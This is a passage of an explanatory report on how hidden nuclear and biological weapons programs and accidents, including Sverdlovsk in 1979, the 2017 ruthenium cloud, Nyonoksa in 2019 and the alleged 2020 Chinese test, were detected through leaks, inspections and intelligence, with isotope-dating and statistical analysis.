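
### How many died

Most of the reported death tolls are similar. Soviet doctors counted 64 deaths, and the compensation list had 68 names. Meselson and colleagues reached 66 by removing from that list three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and adding an unidentified man from the autopsy notes. Alibek said he had been told the number was closer to 105, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

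The team's other sources offer a way to check whether the compensation list missed many people. Of the 48 patients marked as dead in the hospital lists, 46 were also on the compensation list. If it was equally complete for everyone else, the total would be:

68 × (48 ÷ 46) ≈ 71.

Of the 42 people in the autopsy notes, 41 are on the list, which suggests a total of about 70 deaths. If 105 people had died, only about 31 of the 48 hospital deaths should have been on the list. But this reasoning assumes that the sources were independent, and anyone who died in a military hospital might be missing from all of them. The list does include five residents of Compound 19, so the KGB had not left out the base altogether. A few more deaths are quite possible, but another forty would be surprising.

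### How the anthrax got out

Most accounts blame a filter, though none comes from someone who was in the building. In November 1991 the newspaper *Izvestiya* quoted a retired general who had heard from the KGB that a laboratory worker arrived early one morning and started work without switching on the safety filters. A retired counterintelligence officer told the journalist Alexander Pashkov, for a 1992 documentary, that tapped telephone calls revealed a technician had forgotten to replace a filter. In Alibek's secondhand account, as Dawn summarizes it, one shift had removed a filter and a note to the next shift was lost or ignored.

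These three stories agree on the general cause but differ on the details, as retellings of a real event might. The first two come from the security services and may be based on the same telephone taps, so the three do not independently confirm one another. Meselson has said he does not know whether the filter story is true.

It is also uncertain what the laboratory was doing that day. The *Science* paper left the question open, and the officers' claim to have been working on a vaccine has never been checked against records. Yeltsin's remark that "the development of this weapon continued" elsewhere, and Alibek's testimony, make weapons work much more likely. The evidence for the laboratory's purpose still comes almost entirely from personal accounts, which were not needed to locate the source of the outbreak.

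### Access and the Russian position today

No Western inspector is reported to have visited Compound 19. In June 1992 its commander, General Anatoly Kharechko, told Meselson that Moscow had not given him permission to meet, and suggested a conference instead. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to work out reciprocal visits to military biological sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Russia said it had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programs.

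Inspectors visited other sites in the 1990s, but Russia never opened the three military institutes at Yekaterinburg, Kirov and Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk). Andrew Weber, a former American official, told The Geopost that they "remained black boxes to the outside world". The agreement therefore gave inspectors access to the branch of the program that Pasechnik had already described, but not to the branch where the accident happened.

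Yeltsin's admission remains the fullest statement by any Russian leader, and the government has neither added to it nor formally withdrawn it. Russia denies having biological weapons or doing illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Some officials still blame the outbreak on contaminated meat. By 2021 another theory had become popular in Russia, that Western agents had released the anthrax to discredit the Soviet Union. Lidia Tretyakova, whose father died in the outbreak, complained in the Southeast Missourian's *A secret tragedy* that nobody had ever officially told her family that biological weapons caused the outbreak. The region's annual report on infectious diseases had left out the 1979 cases.

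Foreigners still have no right to investigate a suspicious illness at a Russian laboratory. A worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died around the start of October 2026, and unconfirmed Russian reports blamed pneumonic plague. The health authorities told the World Health Organization that there had been no plague in the region and the woman had died of pneumonia of "unknown" origin. The organization could only urge Russia to share more information, according to the Associated Press' *Moscow’s secrecy about a suspected plague case follows a pattern* (2026).

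## Unadmitted releases caught by monitoring networks, 2017 to 2026

After Chernobyl, European governments built up networks of stations that draw air through filters and test the filters for radionuclides. Laboratories in 22 countries now share unusual readings through an informal arrangement called the Ring of Five, after the five countries that founded it in the mid-1980s. In January 2017, it alerted its members to traces of iodine-131 over much of Europe.

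A second network covers the whole world. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs sensors to detect violations. They record shaking in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air (infrasound) and radionuclides. In February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) reported 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337.

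These networks can detect much smaller releases than the one that set off the Swedish alarm in 1986, but they have not made governments more willing to admit releases.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On Monday 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. Most European laboratories change their filters on Mondays, and by the end of the day colleagues in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway had found it too. Ruthenium-106 is a fission product with a half-life of about a year. Nobody had detected it in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl, even after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Within two days the Swiss, Austrian and Norwegian authorities had published notices about the detections.

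Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, gathered more than 1,120 measurements of ruthenium-106 in air and about 200 of fallout on the ground, from about 330 places. The highest reading, at Zimnicea in southern Romania, was 0.176 becquerels per cubic meter, which was harmless. They estimated the total release at about 250 terabecquerels, or 250 trillion becquerels. The 1993 explosion at Tomsk-7, a Siberian reprocessing plant, released about half a terabecquerel of ruthenium-106, and the 1957 Kyshtym explosion released about 2,700 terabecquerels.

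#### Why the isotopes pointed to fuel reprocessing

A damaged reactor releases many fission products together, but the 2017 filters held almost nothing unusual except ruthenium. Several laboratories looked for plutonium, strontium-90 and other radionuclides likely to accompany it, and found no unusual traces. Ruthenium's activity was up to 10,000 times that of any other radionuclide that might have been released with it.

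Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. Some of the ruthenium turns into ruthenium tetroxide, which boils at 40°C, so it leaves with the waste gas while most other elements stay in the liquid. The plant has to trap it before the gas reaches the chimney. About half of the ruthenium on the monitoring filters dissolved quickly in water, which was unexpected for the compound that the tetroxide normally forms. Masson and colleagues concluded that the release probably contained several ruthenium compounds, and that the plant may have begun treating the gas before it escaped.

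Two other explanations did not fit the evidence. One was that someone had accidentally melted down a small ruthenium-106 source of the kind doctors use to treat eye tumors. But each source typically contains less than 10 million becquerels, so the release would have required at least 25 million of them. Russian officials suggested that a satellite with a ruthenium battery had burned up in the atmosphere. Space agencies had lost no satellite at the time, and a burning satellite would have left more ruthenium high up than low down. Measurements at mountain stations showed the opposite. At 3,105 meters on the Sonnblick in Austria, the air held about a thirtieth as much ruthenium as at Klagenfurt in the valley.

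The filters also held minute traces of ruthenium-103, whose half-life is only 39 days. That ruled out a satellite battery, which would have been far too old to contain any, and it gave the age of the fuel:

activity of ruthenium-103 ÷ activity of ruthenium-106 = R × 2^(−t/44), where R is the ratio when the fuel left the reactor and t is the time since then in days.

The measured ratio was about 0.00027. If the starting ratio, R, was 2, the fuel had left the reactor about 570 days earlier. R depends on the type of fuel and how long it was in use, but doubling it adds only 44 days. Masson and colleagues compared several reactor types and arrived at 530 to 590 days.

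The fuel was unusually fresh. The French plant at La Hague waits at least four years before reprocessing fuel, because younger fuel is so radioactive that it is hard to handle. But a physics experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy had ordered a very strong, compact source of cerium-144 from Mayak, the only supplier thought capable of making it, and such a source called for fresh fuel because cerium-144 decays quickly. Masson and colleagues calculated that cutting the wait from three years to two would raise the activity of each gram of cerium by more than 140 percent. Mayak canceled the order shortly after the cloud appeared. This evidence fits well with the idea that the release came from work on the order, but it is circumstantial, and Masson and colleagues say only that nothing in their findings contradicts the idea.

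Mayak's history raised the question of whether the 2017 release came from military work. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* by measuring the stable isotopes of ruthenium on a filter from Vienna. Plutonium fission produces heavier ruthenium isotopes than uranium fission does. Fuel that spends years in a power reactor builds up plutonium, which by the end accounts for more than half of the fissions. Operators making plutonium for weapons remove the fuel long before then. The Vienna ruthenium matched fully used fuel from the VVER, a Russian type of power reactor, and Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one VVER model. The release therefore most likely came from an accident during civilian work.

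#### Why the winds pointed to the southern Urals

Romania's monitoring record indicates that the ruthenium came from far away, although Romania had the highest readings and Russian officials suggested early on that the source was there. The record was the most detailed of any country's, with more than 30 stations that detected the cloud and samples that each covered about ten hours. The eastern stations all detected ruthenium on 29 September, but by 1 October the cloud had moved west and they no longer did. The cloud was already wide enough to reach many stations at once, across roughly 600 kilometers, and it would have needed a long journey to spread that far. Romania's readings were the highest partly because other countries ran their filters for a week, so days of clean air diluted their results. After correcting for this, Masson and colleagues found similar levels from the Urals to southern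 central Europe.

They then calculated back-trajectories from Zimnicea for every three hours of 30 September. Two passed very close to Mayak at a height of about 500 meters, which would date a release there to between the evening of 25 September and noon on the 26th. Two trajectories from a full day's set would be weak evidence by themselves. Saunier and colleagues used a stronger method in *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, comparing a computer model of the winds with air measurements from many places to find the source that best fitted all of them. The most likely region was the southern Urals, and Mayak fitted best among the nuclear plants there. The model put most of the release on 26 September, though it may have started on the 23rd.

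Soil measurements around Mayak were less conclusive. Most of the highest fallout readings came from within 20 kilometers of the plant, but people take more measurements near nuclear plants than elsewhere. In December 2017 a French group, CRIIRAD, sampled soil at eight places, all at least about 16 kilometers from the plant because the authorities allowed nobody closer. Only one sample, from west-southwest of the plant, had an abnormal level. Rain and dust collected from 26 to 28 September at Bugulma, 530 kilometers away in the same direction, contained ruthenium, which fits a release on the 25th.

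#### Russia's denial

On 7 October 2017 the IAEA asked 43 countries whether they knew of a source of the ruthenium-106, and none did. Two days later the regional authorities in Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk ruled out a release from their territory. On 21 November Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, disclosed that it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September. Mayak immediately denied being the source. Its owner, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, said the next day that there had been no incident at any of its sites.

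Rosatom repeated the denial in 2019, and World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* prints its reasons at length. Rosatom said a release of 250 terabecquerels would have set off alarms at the plant and produced readings thousands of times higher than those recorded. It also said that an independent laboratory had checked 250 employees and found no excess exposure, and that the cerium project had at that stage involved only a concentrate with barely detectable traces of ruthenium. A Russian nuclear safety institute similarly argued that such a release would have raised soil levels near the plant to hundreds of thousands of times the norm.

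The soil argument is the most serious of these, because outsiders expected heavier fallout close to a release of that size. But scientists know little about how ruthenium gas turns into particles that settle. If the gas left through a tall chimney and took hours to form particles, much of it could have passed over the staff and the nearest land. The claim about alarms rests on the plant's own records, which outsiders cannot check. Rosatom's statement did not name the laboratory that had examined the employees.

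A Russian regulator who visited Mayak in November 2017 reported no sign of anything abnormal in October, but the release had probably happened in September. Rosatom also claimed that experts from an independent international inquiry had inspected the plant in 2017. This is hard to reconcile with the dates, since the international commission that a Russian institute set up first met on 31 January 2018. The commission accepted that a large release of around 100 terabecquerels had occurred. At its second and last reported meeting, in April, it concluded that it did not have enough data to confirm any origin.

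Hopp and colleagues wrote in June 2020 that no country had taken responsibility, and no admission is known to have followed.

### The explosion near Nyonoksa, 2019

Russia admitted part of what happened on 8 August 2019, when seismic and infrasound stations recorded an explosion at a navy missile range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea. The defense ministry announced that a liquid-fuel rocket engine had blown up and killed two people, and that radiation was normal. Officials in Severodvinsk, a city about 30 kilometers away, posted a notice of a brief rise in radiation but later took it down. On 10 August Rosatom said that five of its employees had died while working on an "isotope power source" for an engine.

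The most revealing evidence came from Roshydromet, which reported on 26 August that samples from Severodvinsk contained strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140. All four are products of fission. An isotope power source is normally a battery that runs on the heat of a slowly decaying material such as plutonium-238. It has no chain reaction, so it should not release fresh fission products. Barium-139 has a half-life of about 83 minutes, so less than a hundred-thousandth of it is left after a day. A chain reaction must therefore have been running very shortly before the samples were taken, so the device was some kind of reactor.

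Foreign air filters provided little evidence about the explosion. Norway found a trace of iodine-131 near the Russian border but could not tie it to the blast. Four Russian radionuclide stations in the test-ban network stopped sending data, Dubna and Kirov on 10 August and two others within days. The CTBTO received reports of communication problems, and a Russian deputy foreign minister correctly pointed out that sending the data was voluntary, since the treaty has never entered into force. Some of the stations later came back online and sent their stored data. The gap drew suspicion, whatever the reason for it. Roshydromet's short list of isotopes revealed more about the device than a distant filter was likely to.

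The isotopes showed that there had been a reactor, but not what it was for. Outsiders could make a good guess because President Vladimir Putin had announced the Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, in March 2018. In satellite pictures of the sea off the range, analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California also found a ship used to carry nuclear waste. In October 2019 an American diplomat, Thomas DiNanno, told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering such a missile from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test. Russia has not publicly confirmed which weapon it was.

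### Isotopes over northern Europe, June 2020

On 22 and 23 June 2020, the test-ban network's station in Stockholm detected harmless but higher than usual levels of cesium-134, cesium-137 and ruthenium-103. The head of the CTBTO published the finding on Twitter on 26 June, with a map of where the air could have come from in the previous 72 hours. According to Power Technology (2020), a trade website, the area covered parts of Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Russia, and a small, less likely patch of Denmark.

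The cesium-134 pointed to a reactor, as it had in 1986. Ruthenium-103 decays away within months, so the fuel had been in use recently. The CTBTO thought the source was most likely civil, and the Dutch public health institute suggested a damaged fuel element in a power station.

The map did not identify the site, because Sweden, Finland and northwestern Russia all have reactors. Suspicion fell mostly on Russia. The company that runs its power stations replied that both plants in the northwest, Leningrad and Kola, were working normally, and Putin's spokesman said that no radiation alarm had gone off. The IAEA asked governments for information. In 2017 modelers could compare when a large cloud reached hundreds of filters across a continent, but the 2020 release was too small for that. If it came from a leak in one fuel element, the plant might not have noticed such a minor fault, so the denials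 may have been sincere.

### The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

The American government now says that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon on the first day of the Stockholm detection. Any such test was almost certainly unrelated, because debris from western China could hardly have reached Sweden within a day, and the cesium-134 indicates a reactor.

DiNanno, by then an under secretary of state, made the accusation in Geneva on 6 February 2026. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls it the first direct U.S. accusation that China had violated the test-ban treaty. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test. China called the charge groundless and an excuse for the United States to resume its own tests, which President Donald Trump had announced in October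 2025.

On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich time, about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's test site. He saw very little chance that it was anything except a single explosion. The CTBTO then confirmed that it had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. The coordinates it gave for them are about 60 kilometers apart, though the sources of such weak signals are hard to locate.

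The two CTBTO statements are compatible because the network can identify nuclear explosions equal to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, told NPR that an explosion of that magnitude would be equivalent to perhaps tens of tons of TNT. In Connecticut Public's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he agreed that the pattern of waves fitted an explosion. But only one station had a usable recording, and an earthquake can look similar from one side. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

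#### How to muffle a nuclear test

The Americans say that China hid the size of the test by decoupling, or setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. In a tight hole, the blast crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a cavity, the hot gas expands first, so it pushes on the walls much more gently. The largest recorded reduction in apparent size was a factor of 70, in a salt dome. Liang cites a National Academies report with an estimate of only 20 to 40 for hard rock. At those factors, if the signal looked like 20 tons, the real explosion could have been 400 to 800 tons.

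Specialists disagree about how easy this would be at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call the area well suited because it lies in a salt lake. Liang points out that China's earlier underground tests were in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite pictures of one group of tunnels from March 2020 and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But the site is large, and a test deep in an existing tunnel might not alter the surface.

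The network's recordings probably contain more information than its routine bulletins. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, compared the recordings for 21 to 23 June with the wave patterns of past events in the region, a method that can detect signals about ten times weaker than the normal method can. It found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the official bulletin had one. That one was an earthquake of about magnitude 4, too strong and too far from the test site to be the alleged test. No analyst had reviewed the other candidates. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 Greenwich time, and Kitov took this as a hint that most came from mines and other industry. The alleged test falls within the same hours, so the time of day does not rule out ordinary blasting as an explanation.

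Radioactive gas would be much better evidence than seismic signals. Kitov notes that vapor from a decoupled explosion can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers missed, though a thick layer of salt would trap it. The CTBTO's statements on the case mention only seismic signals, and Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had other evidence. The public case therefore rests on a faint tremor and the claims of a US government that wants to resume testing. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear program at the Carnegie Endowment, still takes the claim seriously, partly because China has been digging and building at Lop Nur for years.

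The dispute was still unresolved in the fall of 2026. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a September Wall Street Journal report that the two governments had been holding quiet talks amid doubts about China's compliance. On 30 September, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of testing the United States alleges.

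### Detection within days, admission perhaps never

Foreign laboratories detected the ruthenium about a week after its release in 2017, and the public learned of it two days later. Moscow could still deny the release, whereas in 1986 it could not deny the Chernobyl accident for long because a reactor was burning and a town had been evacuated. In 2017 nobody abroad was in danger, there was no known evacuation, and the suspected plant looked unchanged from above. Scientists could identify it as the most likely source, but they could not show foreign governments any harm that would justify a confrontation.

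States also have few obligations under international law in such cases. The early notification convention adopted after Chernobyl applies to releases that could matter for radiation safety in another country. Russia could argue that it did not cover harmless traces of ruthenium. The test-ban treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site of a suspected explosion, but only once it enters into force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first have still not done so, including the United States and China.

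The Soviet government took almost 32 years to admit the Kyshtym explosion, and Moscow took 13 to admit the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The first admission came as the Soviet system was opening up and the second just after it collapsed, both long after foreigners had first heard of the accidents. Better filters can help detect releases sooner, but they had no part in these political changes.

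## How often leaks, rather than inspections, came first

Leaks have exposed hidden programs a little more often than inspections have, but spies, defectors, photographs and confessions have exposed far more than either. Of the fourteen hidden programs counted below, two first became known to outsiders through a leak, and four became public that way. Inspectors were the first outsiders to learn of one and made two public. These numbers are small and depend on the rules used for counting.

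### The rules

A program qualifies if a government concealed it, it was running before anything exposed it, and nobody now seriously doubts that it existed. The last condition excludes the nuclear test that the United States accuses China of carrying out in June 2020 and the isotopes detected over Stockholm that month, which nobody has traced to a site.

A leak counts as coming first if material escapes from a program and outsiders detect it or are harmed by it. An inspection counts as coming first if people with a right of access find the evidence on site. Everything else goes in one column, including informants, defectors, satellites, intercepted messages, released documents and voluntary announcements. That column also includes reactor heat seen from space, because counting it as a leak would make almost anything a satellite photographs a leak.

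We score how outsiders first learned of a program separately from how it became public, since the two can be decades apart. In both cases, we credit whatever first supplied specific and correct evidence, even if proof took much longer.

The totals exclude the three accidents at the bottom of the table because the programs involved were already known. The Chernobyl power station was no secret in 1986, nor was Mayak in 2017, and Putin had already announced the missile that probably blew up near Nyonoksa. The governments were hiding the accidents themselves, and the first sign of a hidden leak is nearly always the material that escaped.

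| Hidden program | Leak | Inspection | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Public exposure | | First knowledge (intelligence) |
| American three-stage hydrogen bomb, 1954 | Both | | |
| Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak | | | Both (informants, then an émigré's book) |
| American nerve agent tests at Dugway, 1968 | Both | | |
| American nuclear-armed flights over Greenland, 1968 | Public exposure | | First knowledge (Danish officials) |
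| Soviet germ weapons work at Compound 19, 1979 | | | Both (informants, then the émigré press) |
| Other Soviet germ weapons work, 1989 | | | Both (defectors) |
| Israel's reactor at Dimona | | | Both (photographs, then the press) |
| South Africa's atomic bombs | | | Both (a satellite, then an announcement) |
| Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 | | Public exposure | First knowledge (intelligence) |
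| North Korea's undeclared plutonium, 1992 | | Both | |
| Iran's enrichment program, 2002 | | | Both (intelligence, then an opposition group) |
| Libya's nuclear program, 2004 | | | Both (intelligence, then a confession) |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | | | Both (intelligence) |
| *Not counted:* Chernobyl accident, 1986 | Both | | |
| *Not counted:* ruthenium release, 2017 | Both | | |
| *Not counted:* explosion near Nyonoksa, 2019 | Both | | |

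### What the totals can support

| Route | First outside knowledge | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 2 of 14 (2 to 43 percent) | 4 of 14 (8 to 58 percent) |
| Inspection | 1 of 14 (0 to 34 percent) | 2 of 14 (2 to 43 percent) |
| Other routes | 11 of 14 (49 to 95 percent) | 8 of 14 (29 to 82 percent) |

The ranges in brackets are exact binomial 95 percent confidence intervals. They assume that the fourteen programs are a random sample of all hidden programs, which they are not. Even under that assumption, the intervals for leaks and inspections overlap almost completely. Leaks brought the public exposure in four cases and inspections in two. The interval for leaks' share of those six cases runs from 22 to 96 percent, so the count cannot establish that leaks generally expose programs more often than inspections do.

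A few scores are debatable. The accidents at Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk started the talk that reached the West, but the fallout and spores stayed in the Soviet Union, and people carried the news abroad. Counting these two cases as leaks would raise the number of public exposures attributed to leaks from four to six. Stricter rules would lower it to two by excluding the Thule crash, which revealed only one of the armed flights, and the 1949 debris, which came from a deliberate test. The plausible range is therefore two to six of fourteen, or 14 to 43 percent, before any allowance for chance.

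Leaks and inspections could rarely have exposed the same program. International inspectors had a standing right to enter nuclear sites at the relevant time in only five of the countries: Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. No leak came first in any of them. The programs that leaks did expose first were all American or Soviet military programs that no foreigner had a right to inspect.

### What inspectors missed and what they caught

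Inspectors missed secret nuclear activity even in countries where they had access. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews half a century of nuclear inspections. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under the standard safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's routine checks did not reveal them. The agency also failed to notice weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

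The standard agreement was never meant to find secret sites. According to experts whom Baker cites, diplomats had expected national intelligence agencies to detect such sites and report them. Diplomats also thought that most countries could not build a complete fuel supply alone, that governments would never accept roving inspectors, and that no good method existed for finding a hidden plant. Baker considers these assumptions fragile. The first proved false in Iraq, and others were true only for a time.

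Inspections failed most clearly in Iraq, which ran part of its weapons program in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. By Baker's account, outsiders discovered the program only because Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2005 study, gives the intelligence agencies more credit, noting that they had suspected Iraq since the late 1970s and had seen considerable evidence of a buildup in the 1980s. Both accounts can be true if foreign governments knew about the program but not how large it was. The table credits postwar inspectors with the public exposure because they established the program's size, though this is generous, since they owed their access to Iraq's military defeat.

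The shock led to the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider rights of access. Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". The stronger system has a clean record so far, but Baker calls it nearly untested because hardly any country has tried to cheat while subject to it.

#### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea is the best example of inspectors finding something for themselves. The United States had watched by satellite since the early 1980s as the country built a reactor, and in 1989 newspapers described a suspected reprocessing plant beside the reactor. But nobody could tell from satellite images how much plutonium North Korea had extracted.

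On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. Inspectors arrived the same month and took samples of the declared plutonium and of the liquid waste left over. According to the IAEA, North Korea presented both as products of the same processing campaign. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match, but the agency found that these did not, which suggested that there was more plutonium than North Korea had declared.

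Plutonium has a clock of its own that is useful for such checks. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock restarts at zero:

atoms of americium-241 ÷ atoms of plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14) − 1, where t is the time since processing in years.

The ratio is about 0.05 after one year and 0.16 after three. If samples from a single declared campaign give several ages, there must have been several campaigns.

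Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, said in the Los Angeles Times (1993) that waste samples had raised suspicion of weapons work and that North Korea had refused access to two more sites. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes "numerous discrepancies" that remained unresolved. Inspectors had caught a false declaration within about a year, but North Korea still built bombs later.

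#### Checking a confession in South Africa

South Africa's case shows that inspectors can learn a lot from a willing government, but that some things remain uncertain even then. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that his country had built six bombs and taken them apart.

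The IAEA then had to judge whether six was the true number. Inspectors interviewed former staff and used the enrichment plant's old records to recalculate its production day by day. They found no sign that anything was missing, but they could not account for about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which was about 5 percent of the declared stock and the amount the agency considers enough for one bomb.

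A cheater can't safely hide as much as the margin of error, however. Suppose inspectors estimate a stock with an uncertainty of plus or minus u, and the government hides an amount h. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the declared figure still looks acceptable is:

chance of escaping notice = Φ(1.96 × (1 − h/u)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

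A state that tries to hide nuclear material equal to a fifth of an audit's uncertainty succeeds 94 percent of the time. The success rate falls to 50 percent when the hidden amount equals the full uncertainty, and to 2.5 percent when it is twice the uncertainty. The National Academies used this reasoning to estimate that Russia or the United States could confidently hide material for several hundred weapons because their stocks are so large, while Pakistan, Israel or India could hide enough for one or two at most.

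#### Who tells the inspectors where to look

Intelligence agencies and the IAEA divide the work in a way the table's categories don't show. Baker concludes that the IAEA finds suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and that nothing else could replace those tips. The IAEA then visits the sites, and its findings carry more weight than a rival government's accusation would.

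Inspections seldom come first, though they can be indispensable as proof. Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA concluded several years later that it had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. In Iran, evidence of a secret enrichment program began to emerge publicly as early as 1995, and an opposition group revealed the site at Natanz in August 2002. Iran opened its facilities to inspectors the following year.

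Visits between friendly countries can also fail to expose a secret program. Under an agreement with Israel, American scientists visited Dimona about once a year from 1961 to 1969. The Israelis kept them out of most of the important areas, and the US government drew its own conclusion from the refusals.

### When inspectors find tiny leaks

Some inspections succeed only because a plant has leaked. Handling uranium or plutonium scatters invisible particles onto walls, floors and clothing, and cleaning never removes all of them. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which can identify uranium and plutonium in amounts below a trillionth of a gram, according to the IAEA. From the isotopes in a particle, the laboratory can work out how enriched the uranium is or when the plutonium was separated.

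Inspectors turned to environmental sampling in Iraq, where bombing had made ordinary accounting of nuclear material impossible. The IAEA adopted the method for routine use in 1996. In 2021 it collected more than 470 samples, according to the IAEA's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller than a Pin*. After 1996, swabs revealed highly enriched uranium in an Iranian centrifuge plant. Later, at three other Iranian sites, inspectors acting at least partly on tips found processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

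These particles escape against the owner's will, so they fit the definition of a leak. This report counts them as inspections because they never left the site, and nobody could have collected them without a right to enter. If they counted as leaks, North Korea would move to the leak column, and leaks would lead inspections three to none in first knowledge and five to one in public exposure.

Collecting such traces from outside a country is much harder. A 1999 study by specialists from 26 IAEA member states, which the National Academies summarize, estimated what a network of air samplers could detect in the Middle East. A plant separating a bomb's worth of plutonium a year releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very difficult to trap. Samplers could detect the gas more than 100 kilometers downwind, so 26 stations would probably cover the places where someone could plausibly build such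 a plant. A centrifuge plant making a bomb's worth of uranium might release only 0.01 to 1 gram of uranium a year, so the same 26 stations could detect such plants in only a tiny fraction of the region.

Plutonium production dominated the early programs, and it releases more radioactive material than centrifuge enrichment does. The old cases are therefore a weaker guide to states that choose centrifuges, where a leak is much less likely to expose the program before inspectors do.

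### How good the other routes are

Informants and satellites account for most of the entries in the table, so their reliability matters more than that of leaks or inspections. The National Academies judged the American record on nuclear programs to be good, finding that "in every known case" US intelligence learned of a foreign effort relatively early and well before it produced a bomb. It had identified the main Soviet plants by 1948.

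A secret weapons program may be discovered before it produces a bomb but too late to be stopped. Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes the historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr on Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, which American officials "discovered" in late 1960. By then Israel had been committed to the project for more than five years and had been digging at the site for at least two. American aircraft had photographed the construction in the late 1950s, but the government was slow to understand what the photographs showed. Cohen and Burr think that pressing Israel's suppliers, France and Norway, a year or two sooner might have ended the project. West German intelligence did much worse, and in 1985 was still telling ministers that it had no proof of Israeli weapons.

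In an article for the political science website Good Authority, Alex Bollfrass, then at Harvard, compared several countries' Cold War estimates. He found that British and American estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, which made the false alarm over Iraq in 2003 an unusual kind of mistake.

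Other studies found the opposite tendency. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Yusuf (2009) surveyed forecasts made since the start of the Cold War and judged most of them too pessimistic, especially those by experts outside government. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), Nicholas Miller examined nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Close to 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct, but accuracy changed sharply over time. It rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960, according to the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*. In 1957 and 1958, analysts who predicted that a country would seek the bomb were right only 44 percent of the time. They repeatedly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy and other countries that never built one.

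Much of the disagreement probably comes from asking different questions. Miller and Yusuf mostly studied forecasts of which countries would want a bomb, and many that could have built one decided against it. Bollfrass's figure is about how far countries had got. An agency can overestimate how many countries will build a bomb and still be surprised by one country's progress.

Bollfrass's later study, *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, recounts that in 1969 Britain's joint intelligence committee promised ministers at least six months' warning of an ordinary Indian nuclear test, but said India could prepare a mere demonstration quickly and in secret. India exploded a device in May 1974, and ministers received no warning. Across the American, British and West German files on India and Argentina, Bollfrass found no habit of exaggeration, except where analysts expected an arms race between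 rivals.

Success rates are also high partly because some of the questions are easy. Miller's sample includes correct assessments of Denmark, Switzerland and Portugal, none of which built a bomb. South Africa did build one, and the Americans got one of three assessments of it right. An agency that always assumed nobody was hiding anything would usually be right, but it would miss every case that belongs in the table.

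### What is missing from the count

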